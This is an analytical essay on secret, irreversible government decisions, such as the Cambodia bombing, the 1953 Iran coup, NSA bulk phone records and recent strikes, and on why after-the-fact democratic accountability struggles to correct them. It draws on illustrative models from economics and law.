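# Irreversible secret decisions and the limits of democratic accountability after the fact

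## What is a fait accompli, and how are democracies meant to correct one?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is an act completed before those entitled to object can do so, which leaves them to accept it or bear the burden of undoing it. The term comes from diplomacy, where those left with that choice are usually a rival state. A government can also present its own legislature and voters with a fait accompli by acting in secret, so that they learn of the act only later. Democracies then rely on after-the-fact accountability, which is the exposure, judgement, punishment or repair that follows a decision already carried out. This can end a secret programme once it becomes known, but it cannot reverse a nuclear strike or, perhaps, a secret bid for lasting dominance over all rivals.

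The American bombing of Cambodia shows the pattern. On 18 March 1969 the United States began to strike North Vietnamese and Viet Cong bases inside Cambodia, in a campaign that lasted fourteen months, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation MENU Begins*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* describes how crews took off for targets in South Vietnam, controllers redirected the B-52 bombers in flight, and staff destroyed the records of the real strikes and filed false ones. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* counts 3,695 attacks. President Nixon kept insisting that the United States had never intervened in Cambodia before its openly announced invasion of 1970. His account held until July 1973, three years after the secret raids ended, when a retired major, Hal Knight, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had helped to falsify the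 flight records of at least two dozen missions.

### From rival states to legislatures

Scholars of international relations long treated the fait accompli as an aside. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, Jackson (2016) found mostly offhand references to it in the classic books on threats and crises, including Oran Young's description of it as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". Dan Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) showed how much this neglect had missed. By his count, reported in *Salami Tactics* (2021), states have made about nine territorial gains by fait accompli for every one by coercive threat since the First World War. Large conquests have waned since 1945, but small, targeted seizures have persisted, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of his new book.

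*Salami Tactics*, which studies how states expand in small steps, models a state that changes the situation without another's consent. The other state then accepts the change or retaliates, and it should accept if it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. In simplified notation, let *p* be the chance that an attempt at reversal works, *V* the value of what it would recover, and *c* the losses from attempting it. Reversal is worth trying only if *pV* > *c*. The state that moves first therefore has a reason to make *p* as small as possible, and when *p* is zero, retaliation can serve only as punishment. As Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing put it, "The former defender is now the potential challenger", since it must now escalate to undo the change.

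Ahmer Tarar argued in 2016 that states choose a fait accompli over bargaining because of a commitment problem. According to Jackson's summary, the state that wants a change moves first because it does not believe its opponent would otherwise refrain from military preparations that block the move or make it harder.

Most of this carries over to domestic politics. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the White House briefed some congressional leaders only after the operation had begun, and President Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak". This looks like a domestic version of Tarar's commitment problem, because legislators cannot credibly promise, before they hear a plan, that none of them will disclose or obstruct it. The burden also shifts to Congress. The R Street Institute's *Congress and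 Foreign Affairs* (2020) describes the president as a first mover who simply acts, while Congress has to assemble a majority to stop him. Moe and Howell argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* that this capacity to act alone, which the Constitution nowhere specifies, is much of what makes the modern presidency distinctive.

The analogy has limits. A rival state has no authority over the state that wrongs it, whereas a legislature can cut funds, pass laws and remove officials. But a rival usually notices a fait accompli at once, and a legislature may not notice for years. The term can also become too broad. According to an article in War on the Rocks, defence planners already use it too loosely, applying it to quite different strategies, including the conquest of whole countries. For domestic purposes, two features matter: the act is complete, and someone with a right to object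 had no chance to do so in time.

### What late accountability can do

Accountability after the fact may do any of four things:

1. remove or punish the person who made the decision;
2. undo the act, or repair the harm;
3. deter the next person who might be tempted;
4. change the rules under which later governments decide.

In practice, these do not always happen together. The House Judiciary Committee considered an article of impeachment over the secret bombing of Cambodia but did not adopt it, and Nixon resigned in 1974 over Watergate. Melvin Laird, the former defense secretary, denied for three weeks that he had ever ordered anyone to falsify documents. The Senate committee investigating the bombing then released a November 1969 memorandum that, as TIME's *More Revelations on Bombing* reported, showed he had approved false reporting.

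Congress also changed the rules. In November 1973 it passed the War Powers Resolution in response to the whole war in Indochina, not only the secret raids. According to a summary by the Heritage Foundation, which criticises the law, a president who sends forces into hostilities must justify the decision in writing within 48 hours and bring them home within 60 days (90 in some cases) unless Congress declares war or extends the deadline.

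Even if the Senate had removed Nixon for the bombing itself, every later president had been deterred, and the new law had no gaps, the 3,695 attacks would still have taken place. Punishment, deterrence and new rules influence people who still have choices to make. Repair has to address the harm already done, and it can do nothing for the dead. Compensation and apology may still be owed, but they are usually a poor substitute for reversal.

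In slides published by NSI (2018), Altman advises states that fear a territorial grab to focus on deterrence and reversal rather than defence. If reversal is impossible, only deterrence remains, and it cannot help the victims of an act it failed to prevent.

### Decision, execution, point of no return, disclosure, sanction

Five moments are enough to describe most cases:

1. **Decision.** An official with the power to do so orders the act.
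2. **Execution.** Subordinates carry it out.
3. **Point of no return.** After this moment nobody can undo the main effects at any bearable cost.
4. **Disclosure.** People able to respond learn of the act. The time between the act and this moment is the disclosure lag.
5. **Sanction.** Voters, legislators or courts respond.

Disclosure can come at any time after the decision, and the outcome of most cases depends on whether it comes before or after the point of no return. If it comes before, objectors can still stop or reverse the act, and that possibility gives them bargaining power. If it comes after, they learn of the act only when it can no longer be repaired, and whatever they do next concerns future cases. The length of the delay matters less. A few hours is too long for a raid that is over by then, while two years may be soon enough for a programme that would otherwise have run for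 five. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar 2007) paraphrases Tocqueville's warning that democracies learn from their mistakes but often learn too late, which here means after the point of no return.

For this to work, disclosure has to be defined fairly strictly, as knowledge firm enough to act on, held by people with the power to act. The *New York Times* broke the story of the Cambodian bombing on 9 May 1969, less than eight weeks after the first raid. The White House ordered wiretaps, and the bombing continued for another year. A press report that the president contradicts and that official records appear to refute does not put a legislature in a position to act. Informally telling a few of its members doesn't either. *Top Secret*, an essay on national security and the right to know, concludes that whatever informal "consultations" took place over Cambodia gave the electorate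 no meaningful accountability.

A government that wanted consent could ask for it between decision and execution. Senator Chris Coons pressed this point about the Maduro raid, which American forces had rehearsed for months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was 'trigger-based operation'*, that rehearsals serve partly to find out whether an operation is feasible, and that this one depended on several conditions aligning at an exact moment. Both men may be right, because even after months of preparation, the time between the final order and its execution may have been very short.

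### One-shot acts, continuing policies and entrenching acts

A one-shot act is a decision that has its main effects once it is carried out a single time. The capture of Maduro is a recent example. When Trump announced it, Maduro was already on a US Navy ship bound for New York. Rubio said the administration called members of Congress "immediately after", according to Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid*. Administrations normally give advance notice to at least a group of eight senior lawmakers, PolitiFact notes, and the Obama administration had briefed that group on the events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

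The Senate's next votes show how completing an operation can remove the means of correcting it. On 8 January, according to the Congressional Research Service, senators voted to advance a resolution that would have directed the president to withdraw American forces from unauthorised hostilities in Venezuela. Five Republicans joined the Democrats. Trump put pressure on them, and on 14 January the Republican leadership raised a point of order that the resolution no longer qualified for a privileged vote because no hostilities were going on, as NOTUS's *Republicans Kill Venezuela War Powers Resolution Before Final Vote* describes. Three Republicans held firm, but Vice President JD Vance broke the tie and the point of order carried by 51 to 50, according to Reuters' *US Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers* (2026). The War Powers Resolution, which requires reports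 within 48 hours and sets a 60-day limit, suits a long deployment but is much less effective against an operation that is over before the first report is due. Even so, the Venezuela resolution may have lacked a majority in any case, since both chambers had earlier considered resolutions to end hostilities with Venezuela and approved none.

A continuing policy is one that officials must renew or staff day by day, so someone can stop it. Britain's secret relocation scheme for Afghans was one. In early 2022 someone working for the government mistakenly released a dataset on more than 33,000 people who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. When the Ministry of Defence learned in August 2023 that part of it had appeared on Facebook, it went to court, and on 1 September a judge granted a superinjunction, an order that forbids anyone to reveal even that the order exists. By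 mid-2024, according to the press summary of the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), the government had offered relocation to about 20,000 people, at a cost of "several billion pounds", without public debate. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who reviewed the order, wrote of a "scrutiny vacuum". He had also warned, as Public Law for Everyone's *The Afghan super-injunction case* (2025) recounts, that such orders invite the suspicion that a government is using the courts for censorship.

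He tried to lift the order in 2024, but the Court of Appeal overruled him. In June 2025 an official review by a retired civil servant, Paul Rimmer, found that the dataset was unlikely to add much to the danger its subjects already faced. The defence secretary, John Healey, decided to discontinue the scheme and applied to end the injunction, according to *What do the Afghan leaks tell us about state secrecy in Britain?* The public learned of all this on 15 July 2025, after a lag of nearly two years. The policy could still be closed at that point, but ending a continuing policy does not undo the acts already completed under it, such as spending. The Cambodian campaign was also a continuing policy, and Congress could have stopped it at any time in those fourteen months had it known enough.

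An entrenching act is one whose success makes its author harder to remove or punish. The classic case is that of the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi in the late 1940s. By his own account, he won by goading his domestic opponents into expelling more and more of their fellow party members, "cutting them off like slices of salami", a phrase *Salami Tactics* traces to him. Each slice removed people who would have resisted the next one. Little of this was secret, and it did not have to be, because disclosure helps only while someone can still impose a sanction. Late accountability can at least reach the person responsible for the other two kinds of act, but a successful entrenching act puts even that in doubt. The kinds can overlap. A single strike that disabled every rival, for example, would be both one-shot and entrenching.

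### The case for relying on later exposure

Most defenders of state secrecy accept that officials can abuse it, but argue that it remains compatible with democracy because leaks, elections and later review bring the secrets out. They reason that citizens want protection and some protection requires secrecy, so democracies themselves choose to let their governments keep secrets. Sagar accepts this point, though he questions much of the rest of the argument. On this view, citizens can do without full knowledge at the time if they get to judge in the end. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson state the condition more precisely. They argue that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details, and that citizens must be able to review those details after the government has implemented the policy.

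Leaks are the quickest of the three routes. Alexander Hamilton relied on something close to them when he asked, in *The Federalist* No. 26, whether a whole legislature could lack one member discerning enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to tell his constituents. Elections set a date by which a government has to answer for its results, which voters can often judge without seeing the files. John Locke gave the example of passengers on a slave ship who eventually work out that they are bound for Algiers. Later review, through legislative inquiries, freedom of information laws and a protected press, is meant to catch what the other two miss. Jeremy Bentham held that the harm done by publicity is temporary and its benefits are permanent.

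Another argument for this view is that asking for consent in advance means telling people, which may defeat the operation or get someone killed. Rubio defended the silence before the Maduro raid on these grounds, and British judges accepted a version of the argument for as long as they believed that publicity would lead the Taliban to the names in the dataset. On this view, officials who expect to be exposed eventually will behave in secret roughly as they would in the open, so a democracy can act by surprise without giving up control.

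## Which secret decisions can still be reversed once they are known?

Late exposure can correct a bad decision only if some of its consequences can still be changed. A government can nearly always withdraw an order, but withdrawing it may change nothing. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a study of reversibility in democratic theory, separates revisable decisions, which someone still has the legal power to change, from reversible ones, whose consequences someone can undo. A bombing order is revisable at any time, but revoking it cannot undo the harm to people the bombs have already hit.

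Andrae also distinguishes strict from de facto irreversibility. It is strict when no effort could bring a lost option back, and de facto when reversal is possible in principle but would require more than a society is willing to sacrifice. He thinks the de facto form matters more in practice, and it is also harder to recognise, because people can disagree about how much sacrifice is too much.

### How decisions become irreversible

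A secret decision is most plainly irreversible when it causes physical loss. Andrae treats war as the extreme case because of the lives lost, and no later inquiry into Hiroshima could bring back the dead. Damage to property can usually be repaired with money and time.

A decision can also provoke responses that its author cannot recall. In the autumn of 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government, in a secret report, not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided otherwise in January 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. A later president could have scrapped the American weapons, but that would not have scrapped the Soviet ones. (Soviet physicists had started work before Truman decided, so American restraint might not have prevented the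 race. The point is only that reversing one's own part in an arms race does not reverse the race.)

Entrenchment needs no physical obstacle, as Rákosi's opponents found. *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (Chaloupek 2004), a review of essays by the German political sociologist Claus Offe, highlights his worry that political elites may consolidate and perpetuate power that a majority once gave them. A permanent advantage gained through AI, if one is possible, would be an extreme form of this. Entrenchment can also protect rights. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 declared that its bill of rights "ought never to be violated", and most people are glad when a government finds rights hard to abolish.

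A decision can also become harder to reverse over time. Andrae describes how a long run of earlier choices can leave one option better than every alternative, even if some alternative would have been more efficient at the start. He also expects reversal to become harder as a decision affects more parts of a complex society. One of his examples, taken from the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson, is the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments, which narrowed the choices open to their successors. A secret programme can accumulate obligations in the same way, through hiring, contracts and promises to foreign partners. A longer disclosure lag therefore makes reversal harder, because these obligations grow with each month of secrecy.

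### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open while studying wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop such land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. They showed that if development is irreversible and time will bring better information, preservation has an extra value, because a society that waits can still develop the land later but cannot undo development. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends development if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, leaves this value out. The result holds even if society is not averse to risk. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The OECD describes this extra value, known as quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible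 commitment.

Suppose a secret operation would be worth +100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3. If the government acts and nobody can undo the result, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If a later review would always discover a bad outcome and reverse it, limiting the loss to 20, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64. The government could instead wait until it knows which outcome to expect, and act only if it is the good one. If the delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90, the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 90 = 63.

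| Choice | Result in the good case (0.7) | Result in the bad case (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, with no way to undo it | +100 | −150 | 25 |
| Act, and let later review undo a mistake | +100 | −20 | 64 |
| Learn first, then decide | +90 | 0 | 63 |

Late review is good enough for the reversible act, and acting at once with later review is slightly better than waiting. Late review cannot undo the irreversible act, and acting at once yields 38 less than waiting. An official who looked only at the first row would see a positive number and go ahead.

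Acting first and reviewing later is narrowly better than waiting, but only if review is both reliable and quick. If review reverses a bad outcome with probability *q*, and the full loss of 150 stands otherwise, acting first is worth 25 + 39*q*, which beats waiting only if *q* is above about 0.97. If a bad programme does 10 of damage each year it runs, review has to end it within about two years and four months, or waiting would have been better.

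But waiting can also reduce the value of the good case by far more than 10. If consultation caused a leak that ruined the operation, waiting would be worth nothing, and the irreversible act, worth 25, would be better. With these numbers, waiting beats the irreversible act as long as it reduces the value of the good case by less than about 64. So a defender of secret action can accept that irreversibility matters. Rubio's defence of the silence before the Maduro raid was in effect a claim that asking first would have done great harm. That is a factual claim, which may be true of a raid with a moving target and false of a plan that can wait a year.

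The probabilities can also be disputed. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the irreversible act is worth −25, acting with later review is worth 40, and waiting is worth 45, so a little overconfidence is enough to make an official prefer the wrong option. In a secret decision, the people who want to act usually supply the estimates. Sagar makes a related complaint about relying on officials to estimate the harm disclosure would do, which he compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

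Delay is also useless unless somebody learns something in the meantime. The OECD treats the opportunity to gather new information as a condition of the argument for waiting, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Advisers might learn more from an hour with a sceptical outsider than from a month of rereading the same papers. A government can therefore often get the benefit of waiting by consulting someone who has a reason to object.

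### Tocqueville's condition

In the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *Democracy in America* that democracies find out the truth by experience, and he counted it a great privilege of the Americans that they could make mistakes and repair them. But he thought that "many peoples cannot await the results of their errors without perishing", in the translation that Sagar quotes. Elsewhere in the book he observed that the Americans had no powerful neighbours and so no great wars to fear. Their ability to learn from error therefore depended partly on geography, as well as on their institutions.

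This limits where the arithmetic above applies, because it assumes that whoever makes the mistake will still be there to review it. If the bad outcome destroys the state, or the institutions that would conduct the review, there is no later chance to learn from it. Tocqueville also thought democracies were poorly suited to foreign affairs, partly because they find it hard to keep their plans secret and wait patiently for results. That observation supports secrecy, while his remark about peoples who perish supports caution in using it. The two are compatible, but they favor different choices when a government is considering a decisive act.

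In 1984, when West Germany was arguing over nuclear power and new American missiles, Offe and the political scientist Bernd Guggenberger edited *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), in which they made reversibility a condition of legitimate majority rule. They reasoned that people who lose a vote can reasonably be asked to accept the result because they may win the next one and change it, but that this reason disappears if the result is permanent. Nuclear waste was a favourite example. In his 1984 essay, reprinted in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe (2003) describes it as something close to a natural fact that will shape the lives of future generations for millennia. Andrae notes that Offe viewed decisions about war and armaments similarly.

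In *The Limits of Legitimation*, a study of majority voting in the European Union, Vobruba (2006) hypothesised that an outvoted minority is more likely to accept a decision the more clearly it can expect the decision to be reversible. He also drew on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who saw that a minority may give in either because it recognises the decision as one made by the group to which it belongs or because it sees that resistance is useless. Vobruba calls the second kind of acceptance subjugation. He does not test the hypothesis about reversibility directly, and people sometimes accept permanent losses, for instance because they trust the procedure or feel strongly that they belong to the community.

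A good reply to Guggenberger and Offe is that some irreversible questions have to be answered anyway, and a rule that stops the majority from answering them hands the decision to the minority. Refusing the missiles, for example, might have been as hard to reverse as accepting them. The legal philosopher Zippelius (1987) was writing in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* when protesters were asking whether a majority could bind them on matters of war and national survival. He described democratic government as a process of trial and error whose decisions remain open to revision. But he also pointed out that compromise sometimes fails when a decision is unavoidable, as in a dispute over the best means of securing peace and freedom. He cited the old Polish parliament, where a single member's veto had destructive effects.

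This defence of majorities is much weaker when the decision is secret, because no majority made it. Those who would have objected never had a vote. They can at least have a say later if the act is reversible, which partly meets Guggenberger and Offe's condition, but not if it is irreversible.

### Is every decision irreversible?

A critic may object that this distinction doesn't help us identify which decisions need special treatment, because nearly every decision is irreversible. Officials spend money, people make plans, and no one can undo what has already happened. Even if a surveillance programme ends the day after its exposure, officials will already have read material it collected.

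The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. In the numerical example, the "reversible" act also left a permanent loss of 20, and late review was still good enough. Whether late review is enough depends on how much remains lost after the best feasible reversal, compared with what was at stake. Andrae requires only that something of roughly equal value be restored, such as a faithful copy of a demolished railway station. He considers a reversal too costly only if a whole society is unwilling to pay for it despite preferring the other outcome. He treats buildings like the Palace of the Republic, the seat of the East German parliament, as reversible, even though Berlin spent more than €100 million on removing it.

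Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on its scale and on the choices it leaves to later governments. A wasted budget leaves a successor government poorer but able to adopt almost any policy. A war may leave it with new enemies, fewer allies, and deaths it cannot undo. Reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases, as they do with most distinctions that governments use, including the one between a minor and a serious injury.

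A more troublesome objection is that inaction can also be irreversible. The OECD observes that both the benefits at risk and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover. Its standard example is fishing fleets, where money goes into equipment that has no other use. A government that waits may likewise miss its only chance to rescue hostages or disable a weapon. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare the permanent losses from acting and from waiting before acting, and to have someone other than whoever proposes to act check the comparison, but it is not a reason to always do nothing.

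### Telephone records, 2001 to 2015

After the attacks of September 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. At first the programme ran on the president's authority alone. It is an unusually clear case of a continuing policy because, from 2006, a secret court approved it in orders that the government had to renew about every 90 days.

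In May 2006, *USA Today* described a huge NSA database of calls. Telephone companies disputed parts of the story, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm some of what it had reported about two of them. Legislators did not know much more. Sagar recounts that Senator Ron Wyden, whose committee had mostly learned of a related wiretapping programme from the press, remarked that May, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." The disclosure that matters here came on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order to Verizon that the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

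Reversing the decision took another two years. In July 2013 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to stop the collection, by 217 votes to 205. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the following month, and bulk collection under the programme stopped at the end of November.

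This decision was about as reversible as secret decisions get. Late accountability ended the policy and changed the law, but it could not give people back their privacy for the preceding fourteen years. For most of them the loss was probably small, since analysts looked at only a fraction of the records. It may have been larger for a journalist's source, or for anyone who stopped making certain calls. If the programme had been as valuable as its defenders believed, ending it would also have done harm, but Congress could have restored it.

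### Iran, 1953

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, the Iranian prime minister, who had nationalised the country's British-owned oil industry. A first attempt failed on the night of 15 August, and the Shah, Iran's monarch, fled abroad. A second attempt succeeded four days later, after fighting that killed an estimated 200 to 300 people. A court sentenced Mosaddegh to three years in prison, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. The Shah returned and ruled until the revolution of 1979.

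Historians still argue over how much the CIA contributed to Mosaddegh's fall. Some give more weight to Iranian officers, clerics and crowds, and think he might have fallen without foreign help. The American decision, though, was a single act that became irreversible within days. If American voters had learned the truth in 1955, they could have ended the aid that was supporting the new government, but voting could not have restored the old one or made Iranians forget how it had fallen.

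In fact, official confirmation took far longer. American magazines hinted at the CIA's part as early as 1954, and the officer who ran the operation published a memoir in 1979. But the US government did not openly acknowledge a significant role until Secretary of State Madeleine Albright did in March 2000. By then the CIA had destroyed many of its files on the operation. Sagar points out that even Jeremy Bentham, a leading advocate of publicity, conceded that one could hardly set a limit on how long secrecy might be needed in defence and foreign relations.

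By 2000, Eisenhower, who had approved the plan for the coup, had been dead for three decades, so nobody could vote against him. Iranians had also already reacted to the coup. When the United States admitted the deposed Shah for medical treatment in 1979, many Iranians feared a repeat of 1953, and students seized the American embassy, holding 52 hostages until January 1981.

Scrutiny did change one rule. In 1989 the State Department published a volume of its official history that covered Iran in the years around the coup but left out the covert operation. Historians protested, and in 1991 Congress required the series to be a thorough, accurate and reliable record. The department published the missing documents in 2017, sixty-four years after the coup. The archives are now more honest, which may help voters judge later proposals of the same sort, but this gain is very small compared with the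 effects of the coup itself.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 22 June 2025 American bombers and a submarine struck three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had been at war with Iran for nine days. Congress had not voted to authorise the attack, and President Trump announced it after the aircraft had left Iranian airspace. The disclosure lag was hours, compared with more than a decade for the telephone records.

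Some senators had tried to act earlier. Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a resolution on 16 June to end any American hostilities against Iran that Congress had not authorised. But a committee has ten days to consider such a resolution before the rules guarantee it a vote. By the time the Senate voted, on 27 June, the strikes were over and a ceasefire was in place. The resolution failed by 53 votes to 47. On 24 June the House had set aside an attempt to impeach the president over the attack, by 344 votes to 79.

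The irreversible effects of the strikes are harder to identify than those of 1953. Iran could rebuild damaged halls and replace centrifuges, though American agencies disagreed from the start over whether this would take months or years. Iran's response may have done damage that was harder to repair. At the beginning of July it suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been tracking more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the agency could no longer say with confidence where all of it was. Inspectors can return, but a gap in their records makes it difficult to prove that nothing has gone missing. Israel's campaign had begun first, so it is impossible to say how much of this reaction the American strikes caused. Supporters of the attack could also argue that a ceasefire followed within two days, and that a public debate might have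 given Iran time to move more equipment.

The later votes changed neither the law nor the policy. They might have failed even if Congress had held them in time, since a majority of senators sided with the president. But a vote before the attack would have required its supporters to find a majority, whereas afterwards its opponents needed one, and would probably have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Congress did pass a resolution against hostilities with Iran in 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate voted 49 to 44 to override him, well short of two-thirds.

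## Does the prospect of later exposure restrain leaders who act in secret?

The best argument for accountability after the fact is that it may deter leaders from making irreversible decisions. A president who expects Congress to vote against a bombing campaign may decide not to order more strikes, even though the vote cannot undo earlier ones. The strength of this argument depends on how likely exposure is, how soon it comes, how much it hurts leaders, and how much they gain by going ahead.

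### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no data. A leader considering a secret act holds back if

q × d^T × S > B

Here *q* is the chance that the act comes to light and brings a sanction, *S* is the size of the sanction, *T* is the number of years until it arrives, and *B* is what the leader gains from the act. The discount factor *d* is the weight the leader gives a sanction next year compared with the same sanction today.

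Let *B* be 10, *S* 100, *q* 0.5 and *d* 0.9. If the sanction comes after two years, it weighs 0.5 × 0.81 × 100 = 40.5, and the leader holds back. If it comes after twenty years, it weighs about 6, and the leader goes ahead. The break-even point is a little over fifteen years.

The act may also protect the leader, for example by bringing a landslide election win or by putting allies in charge of the courts. The right-hand column below is based on an assumed 80 per cent chance that it does.

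| Years until the sanction | Expected sanction | Expected sanction if the act will probably shield its author |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

With the shield, even an immediate sanction would only equal the leader's gain of 10, so a faster inquiry cannot restore deterrence. That would require a higher chance of exposure, a larger penalty, or an act that protects the leader less.

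Some real delays have been much longer than twenty years. After the coup in Iran, forty-seven years passed before Albright acknowledged the American role. With that delay, the expected sanction is about 0.35, and *S* would have to be roughly 2,800 to outweigh the gain.

A discount factor of 0.9 may be too low for leaders who care about posterity, and the existence of presidential libraries suggests that many do. For a leader with a factor of 0.99, a sanction twenty years away weighs about 41, roughly the same as a sanction two years away for a leader with a factor of 0.9. But a leader who expects posterity to approve expects no sanction. Fear of exposure should therefore restrain leaders most when they already suspect that an act is indefensible, and much less when they sincerely believe that a secret strike will save the country.

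The model also holds *S* constant, though in practice delay may shrink it. Between 2009 and 2014 the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, under Senator Dianne Feinstein, investigated the CIA's brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects. An article in Lawfare, an outlet that covers national security law, describes how public outrage faded during the investigation. In a 2007 poll, 27 per cent of Americans said the United States should torture captured terrorists and 53 per cent said it should not. In another poll in 2012, 41 per cent were in favour and 34 per cent were opposed. Two polls are thin evidence of a trend, and opinion might have moved anyway. Still, Feinstein's committee held no public hearings, whereas the Church Committee, which investigated intelligence abuses in the 1970s, held 21 in fifteen months. If public anger fades during a long inquiry, the prospect of exposure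 after twenty years deters leaders even less than the table suggests.

### When the harm exceeds any possible penalty

Economists have studied a similar problem in accident law. A government can let a factory operate and make it pay for any harm it does, or it can impose safety rules beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm in full, whether the wrongdoer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the factory's owners understand the danger better than any inspector, while regulation works well when they could not pay in full or would probably never be sued.

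Shavell put the argument into symbols in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be what a party spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society is best off if the party minimises

x + p(x) × h

A party that faces only liability will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and *y* is everything the party owns. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the party takes too little care. Once the harm exceeds the party's assets, any further harm costs the party nothing.

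In a later paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. Insurance can help a little, since a company with full cover pays a premium that reflects all of the possible harm, but presidents cannot buy such a policy.

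Just as a defendant can pay damages only up to the value of their assets, an official can lose only what a democracy can take away, such as office, reputation and perhaps liberty. These losses are considerable but limited. An official who wrongly causes a hundred thousand deaths faces the same maximum penalty as one who wrongly causes a hundred, which is the loss of a career and life in prison.

Suppose a leader could spend another week checking the intelligence behind a strike. The leader would lose 8 units in momentum, but the check would cut the chance of a disaster from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If a disaster would do society 1,000 units of harm, the check prevents 90 units of harm on average. But if the leader would lose at most 100 units after a disaster, and has only an even chance of losing them, the check reduces the leader's expected loss by at most 4.5 units. That is less than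 the 8 units lost in momentum, so a leader who counts only personal losses will skip the check.

Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model, because the regulator knows only the average risk and a single standard is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Officials who complain that consultation rules slow down harmless operations are making a similar point. Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is usually best, with a laxer standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of liability leads the riskier parties to do more than the standard requires. If liability is weak enough, however, it adds nothing to what regulation achieves alone.

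Applying Shavell's reasoning to secret government would mean relying on later review for most operations and requiring prior consent for the few whose harm could far exceed any penalty. The analogy is imperfect because Shavell's regulator is outside the firm and wants to minimise total costs, while a president may appoint the people who write and enforce the rules.

A small penalty can deter more if it is well designed. Under strict liability, a party pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can lead even parties who could not pay for the full harm to take proper care, because doing so removes their liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. A legislature could apply the same principle by punishing leaders who skip a required consultation and sparing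 those who consult properly but still get a bad result. But parties with very little to lose take too little care under either rule.

### Gambling for resurrection

Punishment also has a ceiling, so a leader who already expects to lose everything has little to fear from one more risk. Political scientists call the resulting behaviour "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats foreign intervention as a problem between voters and a chief executive who knows much more than they do. Voters cannot easily tell whether the executive judged the prospects honestly. Their safeguards, such as removing leaders after defeats, can push some leaders into risks that voters would refuse.

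A president who is losing a war may well keep fighting even when stopping would be better for the country. Suppose that if the president stops now, the country loses 20 and the president is certain to lose the next election. Fighting on has a 20 per cent chance of a victory that gains the country 10 and an 80 per cent chance of a defeat that loses it 60. The country's expected result from fighting on is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 60 = −46, which is worse than the −20 from stopping, but fighting on gives the president a one-in-five chance of staying in office.

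A leader whose secret is about to come out is in much the same position. In October 1973 Nixon had the special prosecutor investigating Watergate dismissed. This backfired when the public reaction led the House to begin an impeachment inquiry, but it shows how approaching exposure can prompt a further abuse. A leader with a decisive act available might try something worse. Raising *S* in the model above therefore discourages the first abuse but makes desperate measures more attractive to anyone who has already committed it.

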